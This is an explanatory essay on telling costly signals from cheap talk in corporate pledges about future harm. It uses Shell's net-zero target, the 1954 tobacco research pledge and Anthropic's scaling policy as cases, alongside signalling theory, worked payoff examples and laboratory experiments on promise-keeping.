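# Telling costly signals from cheap talk in corporate pledges about future harms

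## What a pledge about future harm is, and why it is hard to judge

Companies sometimes promise to prevent harm that their products or operations may cause years later. Makers of cigarettes, fuels and AI systems have done so, usually when public worry was rising and no law required it. Regulators, investors, customers and employees must decide how much to rely on the promise long before anyone can check whether the company kept it.

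In January 1954, after press reports linked smoking to lung cancer, US cigarette makers ran advertisements, such as one in the Statesman (1954) of Salem, Oregon, pledging "aid and assistance" to research on tobacco and health. The oil company Shell aims to be a "net-zero emissions energy business by 2050". Net zero means cutting greenhouse gas emissions to a low level and removing from the air as much as the company still emits. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude AI models, promised to pause work on more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do.

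### Pledges, targets and signals

A pledge is a company's public promise about what it will or won't do in future. A target is a pledge that states a measured quantity and a date. Shell's promise is a target because it states a quantity, zero, and a date, 2050. The cigarette makers named no sum, date or measure, so theirs was only a pledge. Anthropic's promise depended on a condition instead of a date. Companies' own terms are a poor guide to which pledges are targets. Shell calls its 2030 goal for emissions from customers' use of its oil products an "ambition", but it is a target because it states a figure (15–20% below 2021) and a year.

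A pledge binds a company if, when keeping it becomes expensive, breaking it would cost even more. Suppose that in ten years keeping a promise will cost a manufacturer $100 million, while breaking it will cost $30 million in fines and lost customers. The promise does not bind, however solemnly the managers made it. It would bind if the fines and lost business came to $150 million. A promise that holds when keeping it costs little can therefore fail when keeping it costs more. Good intentions are not required, since even a cynical promise binds if a court or a lender can make the company pay enough for breaking it.

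Cheap talk is a statement that a company can make, and later break, without losing anything. Many managers mean what they write in press releases, but a company that didn't mean it could issue the same release, and a reader could not tell the two apart. A costly signal is an act or statement that a company without the claimed intention would find too expensive to copy. For example, an oil company that closes a profitable refinery early gives up money that a company planning to sell petrol for another forty years would want to keep.

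CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal slightly differently, as one whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. That covers promises with penalties attached. It fits less well with one of CSET's own examples, early investment in facilities for testing AI, because the company has spent that money whether or not it backs down later. Asking whether a company with other plans would have done the same thing covers both cases. CSET also counts public commitments to test AI models as costly signals, reasoning that a company loses reputation by abandoning them. Much of the disagreement over corporate pledges is about whether a company loses enough reputation to matter, which is a question of fact.

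### The parts of a pledge

A reader can analyse a pledge by asking who is promising, what act or quantity they promise, what triggers the duty, when it is due, who measures the result, what escape clauses let the company set the pledge aside in stated circumstances, who may amend it, and what happens after a breach. Shell's 2050 target is a good example to practise on because the company states it in one sentence at the top of its *Climate* web page and gives the qualifications further down.

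1. Who promises? "Our target" takes in the parent company, Shell plc, and its subsidiaries together. Shell's cautionary note adds that these are separate legal entities and that it sometimes says "we" for convenience. Anyone who wanted to enforce the target would first have to work out which of them had promised anything.
2. What quantity? Net zero for Shell's own operations and for customers' use of the energy products it sells. That coverage is wide: according to Shell's *Our climate target*, a page of questions and answers, indirect emissions make up over 90% of the total that the company reports. Chemicals, lubricants and bitumen fall outside. Shell may also subtract carbon credits, which are payments for cutting or absorbing emissions elsewhere. It tracks progress by "net carbon intensity", roughly the emissions for each unit of energy sold. Zero intensity and zero emissions come to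 the same thing, as Shell points out, but short of zero they can part company. A firm that cuts its intensity by 10% while selling 20% more energy emits 8% more than before.
3. What triggers it? Nothing except the calendar. Anthropic's promise worked the other way round: the duty to pause arose only if tests showed that a model was close to a danger threshold.
4. By when? 2050, with steps on the way, the next being a 15–20% cut in intensity by 2030 against 2016. The cut stood at 9% in 2024 and still at 9% in 2025. Shell recorded both years as successes, because its ranges for them (9–12% and 9–13%) both started at 9%. That leaves 91 percentage points for the next 25 years, after nine points in the first nine. Shell's operating plan runs for three years and its outlook for ten, and the company states that neither can reflect the 2050 target.
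5. Who measures? Shell does, every year, by its own published method. Outside verifiers check the figures to "limited assurance", the lighter of the two usual grades of checking, in which the verifier reports only that it came across nothing to suggest a material error.
6. What escape clauses? If society is not net zero in 2050, Shell warns, there is "significant risk that Shell may not meet this target". Wael Sawan, its chief executive, put the aim in February 2026 as "a net zero business in a net zero world", according to S&P Global's *Shell casts doubt on net zero 2050 commitment* (2026). A standard legal notice also warns readers against undue reliance on forward-looking statements, and lists "commit", "target" and "will" among the words that mark them.
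7. Who may amend it? Shell may, and it accepts no duty to update the statement publicly. It has already used this freedom on the nearer steps, as the headline of Carbon Brief's *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal* records. Other companies have gone further. In ConocoPhillips' *Our approach to net-zero*, the US oil producer explains that it has removed the 2050 date from its own net-zero ambition, citing slow progress in technology and climate policy.
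8. What follows a breach? Shell names no penalty for missing 2050. Executive bonuses depend partly on nearer matters, among them cuts in operational emissions, but also on volumes of liquefied natural gas, which is itself a fossil fuel.

The target does fairly well on coverage and measurement and badly on the last three parts. Shell has a fair reason for its escape clause, since it cannot make drivers and airlines stop burning fuel. But the clause applies when keeping the pledge would be expensive. If the world had nearly stopped using oil and gas, an energy company would reach net zero at little extra cost, because few customers would still want fossil fuels. If the world still bought oil and gas, reaching net zero would mean turning away profitable sales, and this is the case in which Shell warns that it may miss the target. Strictly, Shell's wording only warns of a risk and doesn't release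 the company from anything, but without a penalty for missing the target, the difference is small.

### Why promises about future harm are harder

If a builder promises to finish a roof by June, the client can check in June. Promises about distant harm lack most of the features that make this check easy.

The people who make a pledge will usually have left before it comes due. Shell first set its net-zero target in 2020 under Ben van Beurden, who stepped down as chief executive at the end of 2022. His successor, Wael Sawan, is now responsible for it, and someone else almost certainly will be in 2050. Delay also reduces the present value of penalties. If a company discounts future money at 8% a year, a $100 million fine payable in 25 years is equivalent to about $15 million today, and it may not matter at all to a manager who will have retired by then. A pledge can therefore bind the company,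 because breaking it would cost more than keeping it, while the individuals who decide whether to start spending on it bear very little of that cost.

The harm may also be in dispute, or invisible. The cigarette makers made their pledge in an advertisement that also said there was "no proof" that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. AI companies face a similar problem, though a less self-serving one. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not resolve this, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A pledge that depends on a danger threshold is only as reliable as the judgement that the threshold has been reached, and the company may have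 reasons to delay that judgement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that the company gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy, because declaring a threshold reached would have triggered very costly measures and so gave it an incentive not to declare one. When a company does prevent a disaster, outsiders see nothing happen, which is also what they would see if there had never been any danger.

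The company making a pledge holds most of the evidence. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic tested its own models at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and also every three months, and sent the results to its own board. Its later policy provides for outside review of its risk reports in some cases, but Williams and Freund still describe the company as "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. The cigarette makers promised an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry", but the industry was to set up and pay for the committee that the board would advise. Neither arrangement is outside verification, which means checking by a party that the company neither controls nor can easily replace. Shell's annual check comes closer, though companies usually choose and pay their own verifiers.

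By contrast, companies receive praise for a pledge immediately. TIME covered the cigarette makers' promise the week they made it, before the new committee had appointed its scientists, and repeated their line that people's health was "paramount to every other consideration in our business". A company can therefore get most of the benefit of a pledge before doing anything to keep it.

Even an act that looks like a sacrifice can benefit a company immediately. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise may have had other causes, such as rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Still, anyone who counts the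 delay as a costly signal has to show what Anthropic gave up, and the share price alone suggests that investors did not see the delay as a loss.

### Was it sincere, is it affordable, will anyone enforce it?

People arguing about a pledge often treat three questions as one: whether the company meant it, whether the company can afford to keep it, and whether anyone will hold the company to it. The answers can differ, and each question requires different evidence.

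Sincerity depends on what the people in charge intended. The best evidence is what they wrote to one another when they expected no outsider to read it, but it tends to surface late, often through lawsuits. Spending is visible sooner but harder to interpret. According to Shell UK's *Jobs and skills*, 80.85% of Shell's investments in 2025 included oil and gas and 9.58% included low-carbon energy. Those shares would be strange for a company determined to reach net zero whatever its customers do, but they are compatible with a sincere intention to follow its customers, which is how Sawan describes the aim.

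People within a company may also sincerely mean different things by the same pledge. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that ended the pause promise in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) maintains that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. A commenter on the piece recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy did bind the company in this way.

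A company's ability to keep a pledge depends on technology, its finances and what its rivals do. It can pass a cost on to customers if its competitors bear the same cost, but it loses sales if it bears the cost alone. Anthropic argued in 2026 that some of the stronger safeguards it had foreseen might be impossible without collective action, and cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security against model theft as "currently not possible". Such claims need checking because the company making them benefits from them, and it may mean only that it cannot act without falling behind. Accounts and engineering estimates help, as does the record of comparable companies. If a rival has met the same standard at a manageable cost, that is strong evidence that others could.

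Whether anyone will hold the company to its word depends mostly on law, contracts, outside verification and what happened to companies that broke similar pledges. This is also the question outsiders can learn most about in advance, because they can read the text and see who has the power to change it. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it described the commitments as a "current best guess" and said that changes needed the approval of its board, after consultation with a trust that is part of the company's own governance. No outsider had a veto. Karnofsky defends this kind of flexibility by arguing that rigid promises in a fast-moving field can tie a company to measures that no longer reduce risk. The commenters replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky may be right that such a pledge should be revisable, but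 the commenters make the stronger case about how far others should have relied on this one. Because there was no outside veto and no penalty, others could rely on the pledge only about as much as they could rely on Anthropic's concern for its reputation.

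## Signalling theory: when a promise carries information

Outsiders who cannot check a promise before it falls due can sometimes infer what sort of company would make it. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, explains when they can. One of its founding papers was about hiring, where applicants know something about themselves that employers can't yet see. Companies making pledges are in a similar position to the applicants.

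### Why a signal must cost the insincere more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones until after hiring them. An able worker produces 2 units of value and a less able one produces 1. Both can buy education, which in this example adds nothing to what they produce. An amount y of education costs the less able worker y and the able worker only y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

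Less able workers end up with 2 − y* if they get the education and 1 if they don't, so they go without it if y* is more than 1. Able workers end up with 2 − y*/2 with the education, so they get it if y* is less than 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only able workers get the education, so the employer is right to take it as proof of ability. At y* = 1.5, for instance, an able worker ends up with 1.25 by getting the education, while a less able worker would end up with only 0.5. A signal separates when only those with the quality in question send it.

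A signal pools when both kinds of sender use it. Suppose that half the applicants are able, that the education requirement is only 0.4, and that the employer assumes anyone without it is less able. Everyone gets the education, the employer pays them all the average of 1.5, and even the less able end up with 1.1 after its cost, instead of 1 without it. The employer can't learn anything about ability from the education, yet any applicant who went without it would be worse off. The same may be true of an industry in which every company publishes a climate policy.

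Free signals are especially prone to pooling. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes online freelance platforms that let workers mark themselves, at no charge, as available for 30 hours a week or more. The marker was useful at first, but eventually 88.6% of workers set it no matter how busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than workers who claimed less time.

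Spence's condition depends much more on the difference in cost between the two groups than on the size of the cost. Raising the education threshold y* from 1.1 to 1.9 makes able workers worse off and sorts them no better. So a company that spends $1 billion on safety has not necessarily revealed more than one that spends $100 million, if an insincere company would have refused to spend even $50 million. The available signals must also come in suitable sizes. Spence points out that if education came only in amounts of 1 or 3, 1 would fail to distinguish the able workers and 3 would cost them more than they gained from it. A chemical company that can only choose between printing a brochure and closing its main plant has the same problem, so its failure to send a convincing signal is little evidence against it.

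Hiring also differs from pledges in that Spence's employer eventually learns what each worker is worth and corrects any wrong beliefs about education. The outcome of a pledge due in 2050 won't be known for decades, so people can go on believing that companies with net-zero targets are sincere, or that they are not. The best substitute for that outcome is the record of similar pledges that have already come due.

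### When free statements still inform

A statement that costs nothing can still inform if the speaker would not gain by lying. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who would be bored in an easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in a demanding one if it is low, so she tells the employer the truth and the employer has good reason to believe her. If the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability either way, so the claim is uninformative. Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling when the speaker wants listeners to believe it only if it is true. A mining company's statement to the fire brigade about where it stores explosives is self-signalling. A promise to protect the public usually is not, because a careless company wants people to think it careful at least as much as a careful company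 does.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that speakers who want to distort the truth only slightly can still convey rough information, in effect by reporting which range the truth lies in.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its product is on a scale from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and a regulator sets restrictions to match the danger it expects. The company wants some restrictions, because a disaster would ruin the whole industry, but it wants them 1 point milder than the danger warrants. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would report 1 point too low. Once the regulator learned to add the point back, the company would understate by 2, and so on, so exact figures cannot stay credible.

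A company that wants restrictions one point milder than its product's danger can still credibly tell a regulator whether that danger is "low" or "high". On a scale from 0 to 10, let "low" mean any danger below 7 and "high" any danger above it. The regulator then sets restrictions in the middle of the stated range, at 3.5 or 8.5. A company whose product has a danger of 8 wants restrictions of 7. It truthfully says "high" because 8.5 is closer to 7 than 3.5 is, assuming it dislikes restrictions that are too mild as much as ones that are too strict. The line falls at 7 because a company whose product has a danger of exactly 7 wants restrictions of 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5. If the company wanted restrictions 2.5 or more points milder than the danger, no such line would exist and its statements would carry no information.

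When a company can make claims without consequence and its interests only partly match its audience's, a warning of "serious" risk can be more believable than an exact percentage. Vagueness is therefore not always a sign of bad faith. Precision starts to help once somebody can check the figure, so outside verification makes a numerical target much more informative.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can either discipline a speaker or spoil communication with the first audience. A company that would like to tell regulators that a safety rule is ruinous, and investors that it would cost little, has to tell both the same thing if both can hear. But a company that would quietly warn a regulator about a defect may say nothing if people who could sue it would also hear. Public pledges reach customers, investors, staff and lawmakers at once,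 so either effect is possible.

Rival AI developers find it particularly hard to warn each other credibly. Each would want to know about an imminent danger, but each also gains if the other slows down, so a warning can look like a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses two such laboratories. A laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in the evidence the two share. Warnings are most credible when the rival is already close to verifying them for itself.

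A pledge also states what the speaker intends to do. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once others believe it. A carmaker's announcement that it will adopt a common charging plug can be self-committing, since the carmaker gains by matching its rivals. In a joint project, by contrast, each partner might earn 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, while a lone slacker earns 8 and a lone hard worker 5. Slacking earns 1 more whatever the other partner does, so a promise to work hard is worthless in theory, though Farrell and Rabin note that real people often cooperate in such games if they expect the other to. A pledge to bear costs for the public's benefit while competitors don't is more like the promise to work hard than the plug announcement.

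Listeners may also ignore cheap talk altogether. Speakers then have no reason to match their words to the facts, which makes ignoring them sensible. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when speakers have no motive to lie, but companies making pledges often have one. A sincere company facing a cynical public therefore needs a costly signal to be believed.

### Paying now and paying later

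Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying one's hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible this way. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished it from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer later, usually through the anger of their own public, if they fail to follow through, whereas they sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops.

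A company ties its hands if it signs a loan whose interest rate rises when it misses an emissions target. It sinks costs if it makes an unconditional gift to an institute that studies the dangers of its products. The gift may help to show what kind of company made it, but unlike the loan, it gives the managers no new reason to keep the company's word, because the money is gone whether or not they do.

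In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that these methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Corporate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | An unconditional gift to an institute that studies the company's products |
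| Reducible | Now | Yes, the company recovers some or all of it by keeping its word | A mining company's cash deposit, returned once it has restored the land |
| Installment | Later | No | A ten-year contract with outside inspectors that the company cannot cancel |
| Tied-hands | Later | Yes, the company pays only if it breaks its word | A loan whose interest rate rises after a missed target |

Real acts often combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend an ally. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. But if the sender can stop paying the installments, its commitment to pay them is only another promise. Without its no-cancellation clause, the inspection contract in the table would itself need backing.

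CSET applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its examples of installment costs include keeping account of how data centres use AI chips, an expense that lasts as long as the accounting does. Its examples of reducible costs include investment in interpretable models. A developer pays for that research early and may earn some of the money back, for instance by finding faults before its customers do. But it would earn that money back whatever it had promised, so the investment makes a particular pledge more credible only if breaking the pledge would forfeit the benefit.

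Combining costs does not always make a signal more reliable. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible when a single act, such as mobilisation, both costs money at once and improves the odds if war comes.

### A pledge in numbers

Suppose a company gains $10 million by announcing a pledge. Keeping it would cost a careful company $4 million, perhaps because it already has the equipment, and a careless company $15 million. A company that breaks the pledge loses $40 million if somebody detects the breach, which happens with probability p, so the expected penalty is $40p million.

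The careful company keeps its word if the cost of doing so, 4, is less than the expected penalty for breaking it, 40p, so p must be above 0.1. The careless company would lose money by pledging and keeping its word, since it would spend 15 to earn 10. Pledging and breaking its word would bring in 10 − 40p, which is a gain if p is below 0.25.

If p is below 0.1, both companies pledge and both break the pledge. If p is between 0.1 and 0.25, both pledge but only the careful company keeps its word. The pledge binds that company, but a reader learns nothing from it because both companies have made it. If p is above 0.25, the careless company does not pledge, so a reader who sees a pledge knows that a careful company made it.

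This assumes that people reward every pledge equally. If they are sceptical, the reward shrinks. Suppose it is 10 multiplied by the share of pledging companies that will keep their word, and half of all companies are careful. At p = 0.2 a careless company expects a penalty of 8. If every careless company pledged, the reward would fall to 5 and the careless companies would all lose by pledging, so most don't. The reward settles at 8, when one careless company in four pledges and four pledges in five are sincere. Scepticism therefore deters some false pledges that the penalty alone would not, provided that people have a fair idea of how often companies break such pledges.

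An upfront payment can also help. At p = 0.2, and with the reward back at 10, the careful company gains 6 by pledging and keeping its word, while the careless one gains 2 by pledging and breaking it. If every pledge required an unrecoverable payment of between 2 and 6, only the careful company would pledge. This stops working below p = 0.1, because both companies then intend to break the pledge and gain the same amount from it, so any payment that deters one deters the other. In this example, an upfront payment can identify the careful company only if a later penalty already gives that company a reason to keep its word.

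### Why a sincere company may still break its word

The answers change if the company pays for precautions now but would not face any penalty for 20 years. Discounted at 5% a year, the penalty of 40 is worth about 15 today. The careful company then keeps its word only if p is above 0.27, and the careless company does not pledge only if p is above 0.66. At 8% a year the penalty is worth less than 9, which is below the reward of 10, so the careless company pledges even if detection is certain.

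The cost of keeping a pledge can also rise after the announcement. With p = 0.3 and no delay, the expected penalty is 12, so the careless company doesn't pledge, and anyone who sees a pledge can correctly conclude that the company is careful. Suppose a rival without the precautions then cuts its prices, and keeping the pledge now costs the careful company 14 instead of 4. It breaks the pledge, because 14 is more than 12. People who expected it to keep the pledge were wrong, even though they had correctly identified it as careful. Even if the company had known from the start that its costs might jump, it would have gained on average by pledging, as long as it put the chance below three in four.

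A fairly small deposit would have held the company to its pledge. If a third party had held 3 of the company's money and returned it only on proof that the company had kept its word, breaking the pledge would have cost the company 15 and keeping it 14.

Patell and Guest (2026) raise a similar problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that standard models assume the sender's aims stay fixed, but governments change personnel and people in power change their minds. The same is true of companies. Shell's net-zero target, for example, passed from the chief executive who set it to a successor.

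A pledge can fail even if nothing changes. Suppose the costs are the original ones, there is no delay, p is 0.05, and the public rewards only pledges that it expects companies to keep. The careful company would gladly pay 4 for a reward of 10. But once it has the reward, breaking the pledge saves 4 and costs an expected 2. The public can work this out, so it doesn't believe the pledge and the company gets no reward. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it famous in 1977 in work on government policy.

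The careful company would be better off with a larger penalty. If the penalty were 100 instead of 40, breaking the pledge would cost an expected 5, so the company would keep its word and the public would know to expect this. A sincere company therefore often has a selfish reason to want its pledge enforced, and one that resists every kind of enforcement should explain why. It may have a good reason. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that proving good conduct may mean giving up too much flexibility, or revealing information that compromises security, privacy or intellectual property.

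Where no law or contract penalises a broken pledge, companies mostly rely on reputation, which acts like a bond that they forfeit by breaking their word. Spence left reputation out of the hiring model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one, but a company that sells every year can. Suppose customers' trust adds 3 a year to a company's profit, a breach would end that trust for good, and breaking the pledge would save 15 once. If the company expects to stay in business indefinitely, the trust is worth 60 today at a 5% discount rate, so it keeps its word. If only five years of business remain, the trust is worth about 13, and the company does better to break the pledge. Customers who see the end coming have reason to withdraw their trust sooner, which reduces its value to the company further.

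A company may be close to such an end because its product is going out of use, because it is nearly bankrupt, or because it expects to become so dominant that customers will have nowhere else to go. Patell and Guest describe a similar case, where a state gains overwhelming power through AI and other countries can no longer do much to punish it. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. A company's shareholders are in much the same position as those voters, because they can dismiss the managers but may profit from the breach.

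### When penalties produce silence

Penalties can be too large, because they also fall on sincere companies that try and fail. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled greenwashing, or making a company look greener than it is, and found that the threat of punishment can make companies say less.

A small change to the worked example shows one way this can happen with pledges. Suppose the careful company spends its 4 but still fails one time in four through bad luck, and outsiders can't tell bad luck from neglect. At p = 0.3 and a penalty of 40, it expects to lose 3 through honest failure, so it still gains 3 by pledging. If the penalty rises to 100, it expects to lose 7.5, so pledging would leave it 1.5 worse off and it doesn't pledge. The careless company was already not pledging at a penalty of 40, so the increase deters only the careful one.

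Enforcers can reduce the problem by checking what the company did, such as its spending or testing, as well as the result. A narrow escape clause can also help if it covers events that the company could neither foresee nor control. A clause that covers high costs would be a mistake, because it would have excused the company whose costs rose from 4 to 14, the situation the penalty was meant for.

### What a costly act can show besides sincerity

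An expensive act can be evidence of wealth instead of good intentions. The worked example assumes that a million dollars matters equally to both companies. In practice, a large careless company may easily afford an upfront payment that a small careful one could not borrow the money to make, and the payment then separates companies by wealth instead of by care. Comparing the payment with the company's profits helps a little, but it is better to compare it with what an insincere company of the same size and wealth would have been willing to spend.

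A company may also have wanted to take the costly step anyway. Spence allowed for this. Education may bring enjoyment or status, and if it raises productivity enough to justify its price, everybody buys it and it stops working as a signal. An oil company that closes a loss-making refinery has given up nothing, whatever it says about the climate. The relevant cost is what remains after subtracting every benefit that a company with other plans would also have received.

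Competition can also limit costly signals. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that AI companies' ethical declarations cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because to do so they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour. But companies may be unable to send signals expensive enough to be hard to fake and still stay competitive. If so, the absence of costly signals in a fiercely competitive industry is weaker evidence of the companies' intentions than it would be elsewhere.

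Costly signals are least reliable when insincere companies gain more from being trusted than sincere ones do. Patell and Guest argue that this makes sunk costs a poor way for a state to demonstrate restraint. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals, because this gives it time to become strong enough to attack, so it will bear any cost the peaceful state bears.

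Pledges that companies offer in place of regulation can have the same structure. Suppose lawmakers will drop a law requiring the precautions if companies promise to take them voluntarily, and the companies get no other reward. The careful company saves 4 by avoiding the law and spends 4 on keeping its pledge, so it gains nothing. The careless company saves 15, breaks its pledge and gains as long as p is below 0.375. At p = 0.2 it would pay up to 7 in advance to convince lawmakers it was sincere, while the careful company would pay nothing, so a generous upfront payment would be a reason for suspicion. The careful company might even prefer the law, which would cost it 4 and its rival 15. Lobbying for the law would then be a costly signal, because the careless company could not afford to copy it.

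## Experiments on promises, signals and public reactions

In standard theory, a selfish person has no reason to keep an unenforceable promise to someone they will never meet again. Economists can create this situation in a laboratory, with real money at stake, and count how many people keep their promises anyway. Other researchers run survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read slightly different stories. These experiments help show whether people believe costly signals and whether a company's pledge makes them less supportive of regulation.

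### Promises that nobody can enforce

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran a game with 230 pairs of people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One member of each pair was in effect an investor and the other a worker. If the investor declined to take part, both received $5. If the investor took part, the worker could shirk, taking $14 and leaving the investor nothing, or make an effort and take $10, in which case the investor received $12 unless a die came up 1. An investor who got nothing couldn't tell whether the worker had shirked or the die had come up 1. A purely selfish worker would always shirk, and an investor who foresaw this would decline.

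In some sessions, workers could first write the investor a nonbinding message. Across two versions of the game (in one, each player got $7 if the investor declined), 57% of the workers who could write made the effort, against 34% of those who couldn't. The rate was 79% among workers who promised to make the effort and 33% among those who could have promised but didn't. This 46-point gap overstates the effect of promises, because workers who already meant to make the effort may have been readier to promise it. But if promises had only revealed existing intentions, the overall rate would have stayed near 34%. It was 23 points higher, so the chance to write must have changed what some workers did. Ten of the 48 workers who promised still shirked.

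*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the game with a double-blind procedure, meant to remove any pressure on workers to look good to the experimenters, and got results statistically indistinguishable from the originals. The form of the promise mattered more. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let people send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had with no messages at all. A company that signs a standard text from its trade association is closer to this case than to the worker who writes a personal note.

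### Guilt, or a wish to keep one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing others. Suppose the worker believes the investor puts the chance of an effort at q. An effort is worth $10 to the investor on average, so the investor expects 10q, and a worker who shirks disappoints the investor by that amount. If each dollar of disappointment feels to the worker like losing g dollars, shirking is worth 14 − 10gq to the worker and making the effort is worth 10. The worker therefore makes the effort when gq is above 0.4. If g is 0.6, a worker who thinks the investor's estimate is 50% will shirk, and one who thinks it is 80% will make the effort. In this explanation, a promise works by raising q.

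The workers' guesses about what investors expected fitted this. In the first version of the game, with messages, workers who made the effort thought, on average, that investors had put the chance of effort at 73%, while those who shirked thought 45%. But workers who have already decided to make the effort may assume that others expected it, in which case the decision causes the guess.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of promises from that of expectations by switching partners. In Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to be generous if the computer gave them the choice. The payoffs were the same as the Santa Barbara worker's, but in euros. The computer then let one student in each pair choose and, in half the pairs, replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. Choosers knew about the switch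 and could read what their new partner had been promised, but the new partners did not know, so their expectations stayed the same.

Choosers honoured their own promises more often than a stranger's, so guilt about expectations could not be the whole explanation. Choosers who still faced the person they had made a promise to were generous 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but now faced someone holding a stranger's promise were generous 54% of the time, about the same as the 52% among choosers who had kept their partner and promised nothing. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word for its own sake. Later experimenters changed expectations directly and found that this also affected whether people kept their promises, so both motives probably play a part.

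If people keep promises mainly because others expect them to, a new chief executive should feel bound by a predecessor's well-known pledge, but if they mainly care about their own word, the pledge loses much of its force when its maker leaves. In the closest comparison in Vanberg's data, choosers who had promised nothing themselves were generous 54% of the time when their new partner held a stranger's promise and 56% of the time when the new partner held none, so the inherited promise made no visible difference. The samples are small (56 and 34 decisions), and the comparison with a company is loose, because a chief executive takes over an organisation whose name is on the pledge, while Vanberg's students had no connection with the stranger who had made the promise.

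The rates of promise-keeping in these games also can't be carried over to companies. Keeping a promise cost four dollars or four euros, and people had to keep it within the same session. A company may face a cost of millions, ten years later, after discussion among people who can each blame the others. On the other hand, the experimenters removed courts and reputation, which give companies some reason to keep their word. The experiments are good evidence that a person who makes a promise often feels bound by it. How much that helps depends on whether the same person is still in charge and can spend the money when the pledge becomes expensive.

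### What public review changes

Many corporate pledges come with a yearly progress report but no penalty for breaking them. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a similar arrangement with a game modelled on the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate pledges and review one another's progress.

In one experiment, 195 students in Magdeburg played in groups of five. Each player held five cheap chips, worth 10 cents each, and 15 expensive ones, worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid each player 5 cents. If the pot held 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Above 50, each further chip cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. Adding an expensive chip in that range was worth 45 cents to each player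 and €2.25 to the group, but cost the giver €1. The group did best if everybody gave everything, yet each player gained by keeping the expensive chips.

Players first chose a group target, then announced individual pledges, then paid in two rounds, and everyone could see every figure. In three of the four versions, they also gave one another marks from 1 to 6, as in a German school, after the pledges, between the two payments or at the end. The marks did not affect anyone's earnings.

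Review led players to propose group targets about 13 chips higher, from a base of 79, when the marks came straight after the pledges or at the end, and pledges rose as well. It had much less effect on payments, which did not change significantly when marks came after the pledges or between the payments. Groups paid 19% more when marks came at the end, which cut the average chance of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. But with only about ten groups in each version, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in nine even if review had no effect. In all four versions, the average group paid less than it had pledged and pledged less than its target.

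Players who pledged little nearly always paid little, but high pledges came from generous and stingy players alike. Early payments were a better guide than pledges. Groups that ended with at least 75 chips in the pot had pledged 23% more than groups that ended with 50 or fewer, but had paid more than twice as much in the first round.

The players seem to have noticed this. When they had only pledges to go on, they gave better marks for higher ones. Once they had seen the first payments, they ignored the pledges and marked the payments. At the end, among players who had paid the same amount, they gave worse marks to those who had pledged more. They also marked themselves more generously. On a scale where 1 was the best, players' final marks averaged 2.4 from themselves and 3.6 from the others. Companies that assess their own progress have the same temptation to be generous, and their reviewers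 rarely see evidence as clear as the payments in this game.

### Whether people believe costly signals

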